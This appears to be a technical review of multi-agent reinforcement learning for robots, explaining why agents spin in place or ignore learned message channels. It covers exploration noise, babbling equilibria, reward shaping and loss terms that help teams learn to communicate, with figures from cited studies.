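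However, a robot without directions doesn't have to spin if it can see. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, trained a navigator with a camera and a partner with a map. In the single-object task, the navigator succeeded 56% of the time alone and 87% with the better of two learned channels. In preliminary runs where the partner couldn't see the navigator's position and heading, the pair learned neither the task nor a useful code. Heading matters for wheeled robots because "the goal is to the north" doesn't tell a robot which way to turn unless it knows which way it is facing. A simple test is to give the robot the goal's direction relative to its own front and see whether the circling stops.

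An agent can earn a reward meant to prevent idleness by turning in place. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds $|v_t| + |\omega_t|$ to the reward at every step to discourage freezing, and also rewards driving towards the exit. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. With the same formula, a robot that can turn on the spot would collect 1 per step by spinning at 1 rad/s in open space, with no risk of hitting a wall.

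Circling also avoids collisions, and for a robot that has no stop command it is the closest thing to standing still. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues foresaw that robots might circle in their obstacle-avoidance task. The robot earned 0.1 per step and lost 10 for a collision, and its lowest speed was 0.2 m/s. Its tightest circle had a radius of 0.38 m, which fits easily in a 5 m arena. They therefore also tested the robots on a circuit too narrow for circling. The robots probably hadn't learned to circle, since even the best of them crashed in 41.83% of the ordinary test episodes.

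Finally, a reward for progress can encourage circling if there is no penalty for moving away, as happened with the bicycle agent in *Examples of AI's behaving badly*. The robot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023) receives 1 whenever it gets closer to its goal and a similar reward whenever it turns towards the goal, with no penalty for moving or turning away. If both rewards are 1, a circling robot averages about 1 per step. The designers subtract 2 per step, so circling gives a negative total reward.

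Some turning is sensible. The agent in *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* circles to look around, then drives straight to the object once it has identified it. A robot that keeps turning long after its camera has covered every direction learns nothing more by doing so.

### How random commands cancel out

Exploration in continuous control usually means adding independent Gaussian noise to each command. Chauhan and Bera's vehicle can travel 6.4 m in 160 decisions, or 0.04 m per decision. If it drove at full speed and chose forwards or backwards at random each time, it would typically end up

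$$0.04 \times \sqrt{160} \approx 0.5\ \text{m}$$

from its start. Covering 1.9 m in a given direction, the distance assumed earlier from the middle of the arena to a sector's centre, would happen in roughly one episode in 10,000. If the vehicle is also waiting for a learned message, the speaker has to send something useful in that same episode.

This matters when short trips earn nothing or lose reward, and only a long one succeeds. If every small step towards the goal brought a small reward, the robot could learn the trip a little at a time.

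### A perfect message that did not help

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in *Latent Telepathy*, their two-corridor task with a scout that sees the hazard and a navigator that doesn't. Each message from the scout contains its relative position and 64 numbers that summarise its camera image. An encoder (a network that compresses images) produces the numbers. It was trained without rewards and then frozen, so the encoding stays fixed while the navigator learns to use the messages.

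On a grid, where one action moves the navigator a whole cell, this worked on all five seeds. Messages with no content, or with only the scout's position or trajectory, failed in all fifteen runs. Wang and colleagues then moved the task to a physics simulator in which the navigator chose forward, sideways and turning velocities ten times per second. They tried six training configurations, varying the hazard penalty, the discount factor, the starting positions and the layout, but the navigator always took the same corridor and was right about half the time in each.

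The message had arrived intact, and a linear classifier could recover the hazard's location from it. To rule out the channel as the problem, they replaced the message with a single bit that named the blocked corridor. The navigator chose correctly 44% and 53% of the time in two runs, compared with 51% without a message. Two runs are few, but a navigator that had learned to use the bit would have scored close to 100%.

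Flipping the bit moved the navigator's average sideways command by 2.69 standard deviations and cut success within the usual corridor from 100% to 41%, but it never changed which corridor the navigator chose. A test of positive listening based only on action probabilities would have wrongly indicated that the channel worked.

### Predicting when noise is not enough

The explanation is that the navigator never tried the other corridor. It started 1.25 m to the side of each corridor's centre and could move 0.05 m sideways per step, with about 30 steps before it had to be in position. It therefore needed an average sideways command of $d = 1.25/(0.05 \times 30) = 0.833$ of the maximum. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaged over $N$ steps, has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The required average is therefore

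$$z = \frac{d\sqrt{N}}{\sigma} = \frac{0.833 \times \sqrt{30}}{0.601} \approx 7.6$$

standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about $10^{-14}$. The true figure is even smaller, because a trained navigator already steers towards its usual corridor and has to overcome that as well.

Wang and colleagues tested this predictor on a separate toy task, where a point has to drift to the side named by a one-bit message. They ran 48 settings of $d$, $N$ and $\sigma$ under three conditions: Gaussian noise, a single choice of side per episode, and a meaningless message. Each setting was run on five seeds per condition, for 720 runs. With Gaussian noise, the share of successful seeds fell from 100% to zero as $z$ rose, crossing 50% near $z = 4.2$. Settings with the same $z$ but very different $N$ gave similar results. Of the 240 Gaussian runs, 138 solved the task and the other 102 stayed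 at chance. The runs that chose a side once per episode succeeded at every setting, up to $z = 18.3$.

The threshold depends on the training setup. With plain gradient descent, it moved from about 3.1 to 5.8 as the learning rate rose. The 720 runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates, which lets the policy's average command drift and so adds some exploration. Still, $z$ takes a minute to calculate, and a value well above 4 is a good reason to change the action space before training.

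The same formula suggests why a spinning robot keeps spinning. Suppose its policy makes 40 decisions per second and turns at 1 rad/s on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 rad/s on each decision. To keep its heading for one second, the noise has to average −1 rad/s over 40 decisions, so $z = \sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. With 10 decisions per second, $z$ would be 3.2. Raising the control rate to smooth the motion therefore makes straight driving much rarer during exploration.

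### Why more noise did not help

The obvious response is to increase $\sigma$. Wang and colleagues removed the message from a trained navigator and measured how different kinds of noise affected it, with 128 episodes for each kind. The correlation time is roughly the number of steps a random push lasts, and zero means the noise is independent at each step.

| Sideways noise $\sigma$ | Correlation time (steps) | Entered the other corridor | Reached the goal |
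|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0% | 68% |
| 0.55 | 30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 58% |
| 1.00 | 30 | 1% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 100 | 2% | 22% |
| 1.65 | 30 | 16% | 11% |
| 1.65 | 100 | 9% | 9% |

The navigator could rarely finish the trip when the noise was strong enough to move it into the other corridor, so it got little reward there to learn from.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the policy gradient weights each action by $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the policy's average command and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise added to it. Since $a-\mu$ is typically about as large as $\sigma$, the weight shrinks as $1/\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves the signal from each step. An optimiser like Adam would largely undo this reduction if it affected every step equally. But they added noise only where it was needed, so the reduction affected only some steps, and Adam can't correct for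 that.

### Temporally correlated noise

Correlated noise lets a random push persist. In the version Wang and colleagues used, each step's noise is $e^{-1/\tau}$ times the previous step's noise plus a new random part, where $\tau$ is the correlation time. With $\tau = 30$, the average over 30 steps has a standard deviation of about $0.86\sigma$, compared with $0.18\sigma$ for independent noise. If the navigator must also overcome its own steering, this predicts that it enters the other corridor in 0.02%, 3% and 12% of episodes at the three noise levels in the table. The measured values were 0%, 1% and 16%, which is good agreement for a calculation that ignores the limits on the commands.

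To preserve the navigator's skill, Wang and colleagues limited the correlated noise to sideways movement in the first 40 of 600 steps. The navigator then entered the other corridor in 22% of episodes and still reached the goal in 51%. Success through the other corridor was 19–26% up to iteration 28 of training but had fallen to 0–6% by iteration 80.

They attribute the lost gain to the other 560 steps, which also send a learning signal and so reinforce whichever route the navigator took, usually the old one. Those steps outweigh the noisy ones by a factor of 14, and by more if the extra noise is stronger. The noise was also being reduced during this run, though it was still 3.6 times the policy's own, so we can't tell from this run whether the other steps or the noise reduction undid the gain.

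Correlated noise may work better for a robot that only spins, because it has no driving skill to lose. For the robot above, noise with a correlation time of one second lowers $z$ from 6.3 to about 1.2, so the robot would hold its heading for a second in about one attempt in eight. Nobody seems to have tested correlated noise on a collapsed team.

### Larger decisions

To fix this, Wang and colleagues made the route a single decision. A small network reads the message and picks a corridor once per episode, and a separate controller, already trained and then frozen, drives there. The network initially picks each corridor with equal probability, so every batch of training episodes contains both routes, and each choice receives credit for the whole episode's return. Since $N = 1$ for this decision, exploration doesn't depend on an unlikely run of commands.

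| Message | How often the route is chosen | Correct corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scout's image summary | Once | 99.7% |
| Perfect bit | Once | 98.8% |
| No content | Once | 49.6% |
| Scout's image summary | Every 30 steps | 92.0% |
| Scout's image summary | Every step | 76.8% |

The last two rows are useful because they differ from the first only in how long the navigator keeps each choice. The network, message and controller are the same.

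The remedy relies heavily on earlier design and training, though. The designers knew there were two routes and trained the controller to obey before the message played any part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a one-step choice, not end-to-end learning by a team. They also tested the encoder on a physical robot's camera, where it identified the hazard correctly in all 102 decisions, but the robot did not drive.

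Designers who can't list the routes can still make each action larger. Kuhlmann and colleagues' policy chooses either a point up to 0.35 m ahead or a turn of up to 45°, and a low-level controller carries it out. An agent choosing at random in open space would typically end up about 5 m from its start after 100 decisions, ten times as far as Chauhan and Bera's vehicle would after 160. The project still needed a penalty against rotating in place, so larger actions don't help if the reward favours staying put. The mapless crowd robot instead uses waypoints as intermediate goals, with a reward of 200 each, and its designers report that this improved convergence.

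### Adaptive entropy bonuses

Agents can stop exploring even a single choice of route. One of Wang and colleagues' networks settled on a corridor while its choice was still a guess. An ordinary entropy bonus is weak in this situation because its effect on an action's score in the network shrinks as the action becomes rare.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the bonus's gradient by the current entropy $H(p)$. For action $i$ with probability $p_i$, it becomes

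$$-\xi\,\frac{\log p_i + 1}{H(p)}$$

where the constant $\xi$ sets the strength. Suppose there are five actions and one has a probability of 99%. An ordinary bonus with coefficient $\beta$ raises the score of each other action at a rate of about $0.015\beta$, and the adaptive one at about $0.21\xi$. If each of the others falls to one in a million, the ordinary rate drops to $0.000014\beta$, but the adaptive one stays at about $0.23\xi$.

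In a StarCraft battle of five units against six, the adaptive bonus kept the policies' randomness steady, and changing $\xi$ had a predictable effect. With the ordinary bonus, coefficients of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17 sometimes led to very different levels of randomness. The ordinary bonus reached a similar win rate at its best setting, so the adaptive bonus mainly made learning faster and tuning easier.

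Zhou and colleagues worked with discrete actions and left continuous control to future work. The formula doesn't apply directly to Gaussian policies, because the entropy of a Gaussian is zero at $\sigma \approx 0.24$ and negative below that. Raising a Gaussian policy's entropy also only increases $\sigma$, which did not get the navigator into the other corridor. An adaptive bonus therefore suits a robot that chooses between routes or waypoints better than one that chooses velocities.

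The same loss of variety can affect methods that search over whole policies. *Scalable Accelerated Decentralized Multi-Robot Policy Search in Continuous Observation Spaces* (2017) describes a search that draws candidate policies from a distribution. If the search learns too fast, the distribution narrows until every draw is identical. The paper's remedy is to inject entropy.

### Varied starting positions

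Starting a robot closer to a place it never reaches makes it more likely to get there by chance. Halving the navigator's sideways distance would lower $z$ from 7.6 to 3.8, a value at which some seeds in the toy task succeeded. This isn't guaranteed to work, since Wang and colleagues varied the curriculum of starting positions, among other things, across six configurations that all failed.

Variety also prevents a robot from learning only one route, which seems to have happened to Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues' robot with five starting positions. In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Long, Fan and colleagues first trained 20 robots with random starts and goals in an open space, then 58 robots in more varied scenes with obstacles. Only the second-stage policy could get two groups past each other in a corridor. In the follow-up,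 *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), robots with the first-stage policy tended to stop when another robot blocked them, while those with the second-stage policy kept moving smoothly. The second stage also involved more training and more robots, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

### Penalties on turning

Penalising the turn rate can discourage spinning, but it can also discourage the turns robots make to avoid collisions. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues replaced the fixed reward per step with $v - |\omega|$, which rewards speed and penalises turning. The robots then drove at top speed and turned as little as possible. With the larger camera images, collisions rose from 41.83% to 70.5% of episodes in the obstacle test and from 48% to 58.25% on the circuit. The turning penalty may be responsible for only part of this increase,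 because the new reward also favoured speed.

A milder penalty may not apply to the spinning at all. To smooth the motion, Long and colleagues subtract $0.1|\omega|$ from the reward, but only when the turn rate exceeds 0.7 rad/s. A robot driving at 0.1 m/s and turning at 0.6 rad/s would move in a circle of radius 0.17 m and receive no penalty.

Penalising a lack of travel is safer here too. Kuhlmann and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the robot is within about 9 cm of all its positions over the last three steps. The robot can turn twice, by up to 90° in total, without a penalty, but a 180° turn takes four steps and is penalised by 1 in total. This penalty is large compared with the others in that task. It brings the total penalty for staying put for a whole episode to about 45, while the penalty for crashing immediately is only about 10, so a robot that can't find a viewpoint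 does better by driving into a wall.

*Efficient Environment Design for Multi-Robot Navigation via Continuous Control* (2025) instead bases part of the reward on whether a robot has already visited a state in the current episode. This discourages spinning only if the record of visited states leaves out the robot's heading, because otherwise each new angle counts as a new state. The record also has to use fairly coarse cells, or a robot driving in a small circle can keep reaching new ones. Like an idleness penalty, a large penalty for revisiting can discourage robots from giving way at a doorway.

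## Why a learned message channel goes unused

In Wang and colleagues' corridors, the navigator ignored a perfect message because it never tried the other route. More often, the message is meaningless at first. The speaker must learn what to send while the listener learns how to respond, and each can learn only from the other's current behavior.

### The babbling equilibrium

In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither agent can do better by changing alone, because a speaker that starts sending informative messages gains nothing while the listener ignores them, and a listener that starts reacting to noise only makes mistakes.

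*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that if sending messages carries no penalty, there is always an equilibrium in which the channel goes unused. Any equilibrium of the game without a channel remains an equilibrium when one is added, provided the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them. A run that ends with an unused channel may therefore have converged properly, but to a poor equilibrium, and widening the channel would not remove that equilibrium.

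Teams can get stuck with an unused channel even though an untrained speaker's messages are never perfectly random. The speaker would have a reason to strengthen any slight regularity that the listener picked up, but Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) argue in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the listener often doesn't pick one up. If the task has a single deterministic best policy without messages, the listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random, which leaves the speaker with nothing to learn from. An entropy bonus on the messages gives the speaker some of the randomness it needs to explore, but makes the problem worse by also pushing its messages back towards noise.

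### When a weak message is not worth following

Suppose a robot earns 1 if it drives to whichever of two pads is live. The left pad is live 70% of the time. Only a second agent, the speaker, can see which pad is live, and it can send the robot one of two symbols, L or R. Without messages, the robot should always drive left, which earns 0.7 on average.

Now suppose the speaker names the live pad correctly with probability $r$. A robot that follows the messages earns $r$, so following is worthwhile only if $r > 0.7$. With $r = 0.6$, the right pad is live after an R with probability

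$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.39$$

and left is still the better bet. The speaker's messages depend on what it sees, so they would pass a test for positive signalling, but the robot is right to ignore them.

Whether the team escapes depends on which agent learns faster. Let the robot always drive left after an L, and drive right after an R with probability $f$. Let $a$ be the probability that the speaker sends R when the right pad is live, and $b$ the probability that it sends R when the left pad is live. The expected reward is

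$$J = 0.7\,(1 - bf) + 0.3\,af$$

Its slope in $f$ is $0.3a - 0.7b$. For a random speaker, with $a = b = 0.5$, this is −0.2, so the robot learns to ignore R. Meanwhile the speaker improves, but its slopes in $a$ and $b$ are $0.3f$ and $-0.7f$, so it learns more slowly the less the robot reacts. If both take small gradient steps at the same rate, the speaker becomes useful before $f$ reaches zero only if $f$ starts above about 0.26. Otherwise, the speaker's slopes become zero and the team stays at 0.7.

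With an entropy bonus, the robot must react to messages more often before the speaker learns to send reliable ones. If the speaker earns an extra $\beta$ times the entropy of its message, its best policy names the live pad with probability $1/(1+e^{-f/\beta})$, which exceeds 0.7 only if $f$ is above $0.85\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a robot that reacts to fewer than 8.5% of R messages will never hear a message worth following, however long the speaker trains.

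If both pads were equally likely, any accuracy above 50% would be worth following. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the same difference between equally and unequally likely states in a model of evolving populations that is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, babbling is unstable and almost every starting population ends up with a perfect code. When one state is more likely than the other, some populations settle on babbling, and more of them do so as the difference grows. With three states, populations can also get stuck on a partial code in which one signal stands for two states, even if the states are equally likely.

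In Skyrms's model, a little random mutation can destabilise babbling, unless one state is much more likely than the other. Mutation can do this because it produces whole strategies, including receivers that always follow the signals. By contrast, an entropy bonus on a robot's actions only makes the robot drive at random, whichever symbol it receives, so the speaker learns nothing from its response.

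The 70% threshold also depends on the robot having to choose between left and right. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a Q-learning sender whose receiver can pick any number and loses the square of its error. Even a faintly informative message then shifts the receiver's best guess slightly, giving the sender some feedback. When sender and receiver want the same outcome, the sender learns to communicate even from a completely uninformative start, and stable outcomes in the baseline setting achieve at least 98% of the possible gain. Yet this receiver also has a single best guess without messages, the average. The condition given by Eccles and colleagues should therefore also require that the best action without messages beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

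This receiver is also far more capable than a novice robot, because it always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it perfectly. Exploration still distorts their communication, because the receiver knows that any message may be a random experiment and reacts cautiously, which leads the sender to exaggerate.

### How often learning from reward alone fails

Eccles and colleagues tested this problem with two agents that each saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the digits. Without extra help, all 50 runs ended at a reward of about 0.1, which is what the listener can earn by guessing the speaker's digit. Eccles and colleagues also calculated that, throughout training, neither agent could gain much from even the best possible use of the channel, given what the other was doing.

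The threshold argument can't fully explain this failure. The ten digits are about equally common, so no guess is much better than the rest, and even a weakly informative message should have been worth following. Noise is a more likely cause. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) points out that an untrained speaker describes similar situations with different messages, which makes it hard for the listener to connect a symbol with an action. The speaker has a similar problem, because a good message earns no reward if the listener responds badly.

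Agents do sometimes learn to use the channel from reward alone. In a second task, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. The agents learned a useful code in 14 of 50 runs. Even these successful teams often learned only part of a code, in which the finder reported on a single tunnel and its partner had to search the others.

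### What the robot does instead

A listener that learns nothing from its messages uses the policy with the highest expected reward without that information. The rewards determine whether that policy involves moving. The table extends the two-pad example by adding a penalty for making the trip.

| Left pad live | Cost of a trip | Best policy without messages | Accuracy at which following pays |
|---|---|---|---|
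| 50% | 0 | Drive to either pad | Above 50% |
| 70% | 0 | Always drive left | Above 70% |
| 50% | 0.6 | Stand still | Above 60% |

The last row shows how a robot that stands still can leave the channel unused. The pads are equally likely, which would normally make babbling unstable. But a blind trip earns an average of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.6, so standing still becomes the single best policy, and the robot should ignore any message that is less than 60% accurate. Once it stands still whatever message it receives, the speaker's choice of symbol has no effect on the reward. If the penalty were only 0.4, the robot would drive anyway, and the slightest information would be useful. Reducing a movement penalty could therefore lead the agents to use a channel they had ignored, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

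In other tasks, an agent that ignores messages moves to a compromise position. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained a speaker that knew the colour of the target landmark and a listener that could see three landmarks but didn't know which was the target. The listener's reward depended on its distance from the target. With several standard methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. In one illustrated case, the speaker sent the same message throughout. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the middle minimises the expected penalty for a listener with no information about which landmark is the target.

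Lowe, Wu and colleagues suspected that the agents lacked a consistent learning signal, because the speaker is penalised for a correct message whenever the listener moves the wrong way. They found that standard policy-gradient methods could learn if the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step, or if the agents and landmarks always started in the same evenly spaced positions. Both changes make it easier to trace a reward back to a message. With their own method, which gives each agent a centralised critic, the listener reached the target 84% of the time.

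The task remains difficult. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that five learning methods, run with 25 seeds each, all failed on it. Their average returns were between −25.64 and −25.88, far below the success threshold of −10. However, they trained for only 750,000 steps, so some runs may have been still learning slowly rather than stuck.

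The reward for progress may explain why a team sometimes escapes collapse even though its fallback is to stand still, as Chauhan and Bera's ground vehicle did with its learned channel. If the vehicle starts in the middle of the arena, as assumed earlier, driving half a metre towards the sector named in a message brings it 0.5 m closer if the message is right, and takes it about 0.21 m further away on average if it is wrong. Short drives therefore earn a positive progress reward on average once about 30% of messages are right, compared with 25% by chance. A speaker can reach that quite easily early in training. If only arrival earned a reward, the speaker would have to become useful before the vehicle stopped attempting long trips.

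### Too little bandwidth

A message channel may fail because it is too narrow. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* has results that bear on this. Two agents on a grid have 200 steps to get onto two different goals, and each sees only what is within two cells. The table gives their success rates.

| Messages | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned | 30.8% | 12.2% |
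| Engineered | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The learned message is a single bit per step, and only the reward determines its meaning. An agent produces the engineered message by simulating its next three steps with a small learned model and compressing the result with a second network. The designers decided what the engineered message should be about, but training still determined which symbols to use.

The engineered message has eight components with eight possible symbols each, which comes to 24 bits. (Chauhan and Bera describe its size as unknown, but the paper's list of settings gives both numbers.) The better sender had 24 times the bandwidth and an initial advantage in choosing what to send, and the success rates don't show how much each contributed.

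Widening the learned channel didn't help. Of the 17 configurations listed, only two succeeded more than 1% of the time, and both used one symbol per step with two or three possible values. Even two binary symbols per step failed. The paper suggests that a larger message space adds noise and makes it harder to assign credit to any one message. This is good evidence that more bandwidth alone doesn't solve the problem, but one bit may still have been too few, even if two were too hard to learn.

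The 0.0% success rate without messages also does not establish the paper's claim that communication is necessary, because a scripted pair could succeed every time without it. Each agent has enough time to visit all 100 cells of the smaller grid and note both goals. The first agent then goes to whichever goal comes first in reading order, and the second goes to the other. The trained agents remembered only their last four observations, so they couldn't have followed this script. But by a rough calculation, even two agents wandering at random would succeed about 3% of the time. The team without messages had evidently collapsed, so comparing the other teams with it overstates the value of messages.

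Messages can also waste bandwidth. Chauhan and Bera prove that the best message carries only what affects the listener's choice of action, which may be much less than the speaker sees. In a small example that they solved exactly, a code designed to reproduce the speaker's observation lost 47% of the benefit that communication could have provided with the same number of bits, though that figure is specific to the example.

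If the agents have partly conflicting rewards, extra bandwidth may be unusable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a classic result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a speaker reports a number between 0 and 1 but wants the listener to guess too high. If the speaker wants the guess to be 0.05 too high, no equilibrium has more than three distinct messages, and at 0.25 the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages carry no information. A team with one shared reward doesn't have this problem, but designers who give each robot its own shaping rewards could create it by accident.

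### The same two bits in three bodies

Chauhan and Bera removed the bandwidth difference by giving a learned sender and an engineered one the same four symbols, or 2 bits per decision. In each of their three simulated tasks, only the sender can see a variable that takes one of four values. The engineered sender follows a script that assigns one symbol to each value, so only its partner has to learn.

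The tasks differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other, which Chauhan and Bera call physical coupling:

- **No coupling.** The drone and the ground vehicle can't affect each other physically.
- **Partial coupling.** The two robot arms hold their bar by friction alone. The arm that can't see the target also receives no readings of the bar's position, speed or tilt, or of its partner's hand, so it can't simply follow the bar.
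- **Rigid coupling.** Two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles to a place that only one of them can see.

They trained every combination with PPO for 15 million steps on 25 seeds. The table gives the mean success rates. The last column is for a team whose receiver gets the hidden information through a channel without the 2-bit limit.

| Coupling | Silence | Learned sender | Engineered sender | Unlimited channel |
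|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Partial | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Rigid | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the partially coupled arms, the engineered sender beat the learned one by 0.374, with a 95% margin of error of 0.125. The learned sender beat silence by only 0.068, with a margin of 0.163, so it may have added nothing. Two bits were enough for this task, so too little bandwidth can't explain the gap.

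A poor choice of learning method might explain why the channel goes unused, so Chauhan and Bera tried two other ways of training a 2-bit channel, both of which had done slightly better than theirs in the drone task. ST-DRU, a variant of DIAL's method for turning real numbers into bits, scored 0.486, no better than silence. RIAL scored 0.691, significantly better than silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. Some learned channels therefore help the arms, and the main channel's result shouldn't be generalized to all of them. Replacing the separate critics with MAPPO's shared one left the learned sender at 0.531 over 11 seeds.

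Coupling is a less certain cause of the differences between the tasks, because the tasks also involve different robots, goals and rewards. A cleaner test would compare the same two arms with and without the bar readings. Chauhan and Bera built a switch to turn the readings on and off, but have only run the arms with them off.

How much reward a team can get without communicating may matter as much. The drone team gets none without a code, but the arms succeed half the time without messages because the arm that can see the target can sometimes move the bar there by itself. If an arm starts reacting to messages before their meaning is settled, the team could lose some of those successes. This explanation is a conjecture, though it would fit the threshold in the two-pad example.

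### A speaker with a trained listener

If the channel had enough bandwidth, three explanations remain. The channel may be unable to represent a useful code, the agents may never learn one, or they may learn one and then lose it.

To separate them, Chauhan and Bera restarted training from arms that had learned with the engineered sender, so the listener already reacted sensibly to four symbols but the speaker had never learned to send any. They also reset the codebook, so nothing about the channel itself carried over to the new run. The mean success rate of the learned sender rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Sixteen seeds improved, two got worse and seven did not change. The remaining gap to the engineered sender was 0.079, small enough to be due to chance.

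They conclude by elimination that training from scratch fails because it can't find a working code. The channel can represent one, since the restarted teams solved the task with a learned 2-bit code. That code lasted through 15 million steps of further training, so it doesn't simply decay.

This is probably right, and a second comparison in the same data supports it. A novice listener usually learned from a competent speaker in the engineered condition, and a novice speaker usually learned from a competent listener after the restart. The team failed mainly when two novices had to learn together. The Q-learning sender of Calvano and colleagues also escaped from babbling when paired with a receiver that always responded well.

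The result is still confounded, though, because the restarted teams also inherited motor skills and a critic, and trained for twice as long. All the experiments used PPO, and teams might learn the code from scratch with another optimiser or a longer run.

Chauhan and Bera argue that these confounds inflate the size of the gain but don't affect the elimination. The confounds may weaken the elimination too. Some silent teams mostly succeed at this task, so better motor skills could raise the success rate even if the new messages meant nothing. They report no restarted team without a channel, which would have shown whether the messages contributed to the gain. Shuffling the restarted teams' messages between episodes would be an even easier check. The original runs may also have found a code and lost it, even though a code survived after the restart. Saved checkpoints from those runs could show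 whether their messages were ever informative.

A trained listener helps only if the speaker can adapt to it, so a listener swapped in from another run will probably do poorly until the speaker has retrained. In the drone task, Chauhan and Bera paired speakers and listeners from different seeds, all of which had learned to communicate well with their own partners. Success fell from 0.980 to 0.144, below the scripted driver's 0.242. Matching the symbols by relabelling them recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

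### Codes that come and go

Some evidence suggests that teams can lose a useful code. In *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2023) trained two agents to divide a set of goods when each knew only its own preferences. Learning seemed to oscillate between helpful and unhelpful codes. The oscillation didn't show in averages over 30 runs because the runs oscillated at different times.

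The agents had little to gain from talking in this game. In simulations, the best score without messages was about 0.92 out of 1, and agents that learned their messages from reward alone reached 0.94 to 0.95 at their best. In a second game, one agent guessed a hidden sequence with help from another. Agents could earn at most 0.11 in that game without messages, and those that learned from reward alone reached 0.69 to 0.78. The games differ in many ways, but it makes sense that training preserves a code less reliably when losing it lowers the reward by only a few hundredths.

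### Channels that nobody needs

The rigidly coupled humanoids succeeded 99.9% of the time without communicating, and no channel raised that by more than 0.1 percentage points. Chauhan and Bera explain that each humanoid can feel through the handles where its partner is going, so the box already conveys what a message would. The task may also be so easy that there is almost no room for improvement. In either case, an unused channel is not a fault in this task, and trying to revive it would waste effort.

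The perfect-channel test described earlier also detects this case. If a team with a perfect channel does no better than a well-trained silent team, a learned code cannot improve the result. With the arms, the team scored 0.984 with a perfect channel and the silent team scored 0.494, so a silent channel was worth repairing.

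## Getting a message channel into use and keeping it there

Most remedies for an unused channel train either the speaker or the listener on something besides the team's reward, so that the other agent has something to respond to. The simplest adds one or two terms to the agents' loss functions and leaves the task and the network unchanged.

### The signalling loss

Eccles and colleagues proposed two such terms in 2019, one for the speaker and one for the listener. The obvious goal for the speaker is high mutual information, $H(m) - H(m|x)$, between its message $m$ and its history $x$. Maximising this directly by gradient descent led to poor solutions, and they suggest two reasons. First, the gradient of the entropy becomes infinite as the speaker's choice becomes certain. Second, the speaker gets locked into its early choices. Suppose it always sends A when the left pad is live, but B would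 be better. To change over gradually, it must at some point send A and B about equally often, which means an entropy of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a loss that rewards low entropy penalises every step towards that point.

Their signalling loss therefore gives the speaker a target entropy instead of pushing it to zero:

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda H(\bar m) + \bigl(H(m|x) - H_{\text{target}}\bigr)^2$$

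$H(\bar m)$ is the entropy of the messages averaged over a batch of episodes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The target is typically half the maximum possible entropy. With 20 symbols that is about 1.5, the entropy of an even choice among four or five of them. With four symbols it is exactly $\ln 2$, just enough for the speaker to swap one symbol for another. On a one-bit channel it is only 0.35, so the speaker would still have to cross a penalised region to change its code, but raising the target to $\ln 2$ would make its messages completely random.

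### The listening loss

The listener's term rewards it for acting differently when it receives messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a|x) - \bar\pi(a|x')\bigr|$$

Here $x$ is the listener's history and $x'$ is the same history with all messages removed. Eccles and colleagues estimate $\bar\pi$, the listener's average behaviour without messages, by feeding the network zeros in place of messages and training it to predict the ordinary action probabilities. The loss is zero for a listener that ignores the channel. Because $x'$ leaves out earlier messages as well as the latest one, a listener also gets credit for storing a message and acting on it later.

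They trained 50 pairs of agents with each combination of losses on the digit-sum and Treasure Hunt tasks described earlier. A run counts as good if its final reward exceeds 0.2 for digit sums or 13 for Treasure Hunt, where 13 was the best result in 50 runs without a channel.

| Added losses | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Mean reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
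| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain from using the channel better. The listener's possible gain rose first with the signalling loss, while the speaker's rose first with the listening loss, as we would expect if applying a loss to one agent gives the other something to learn from.

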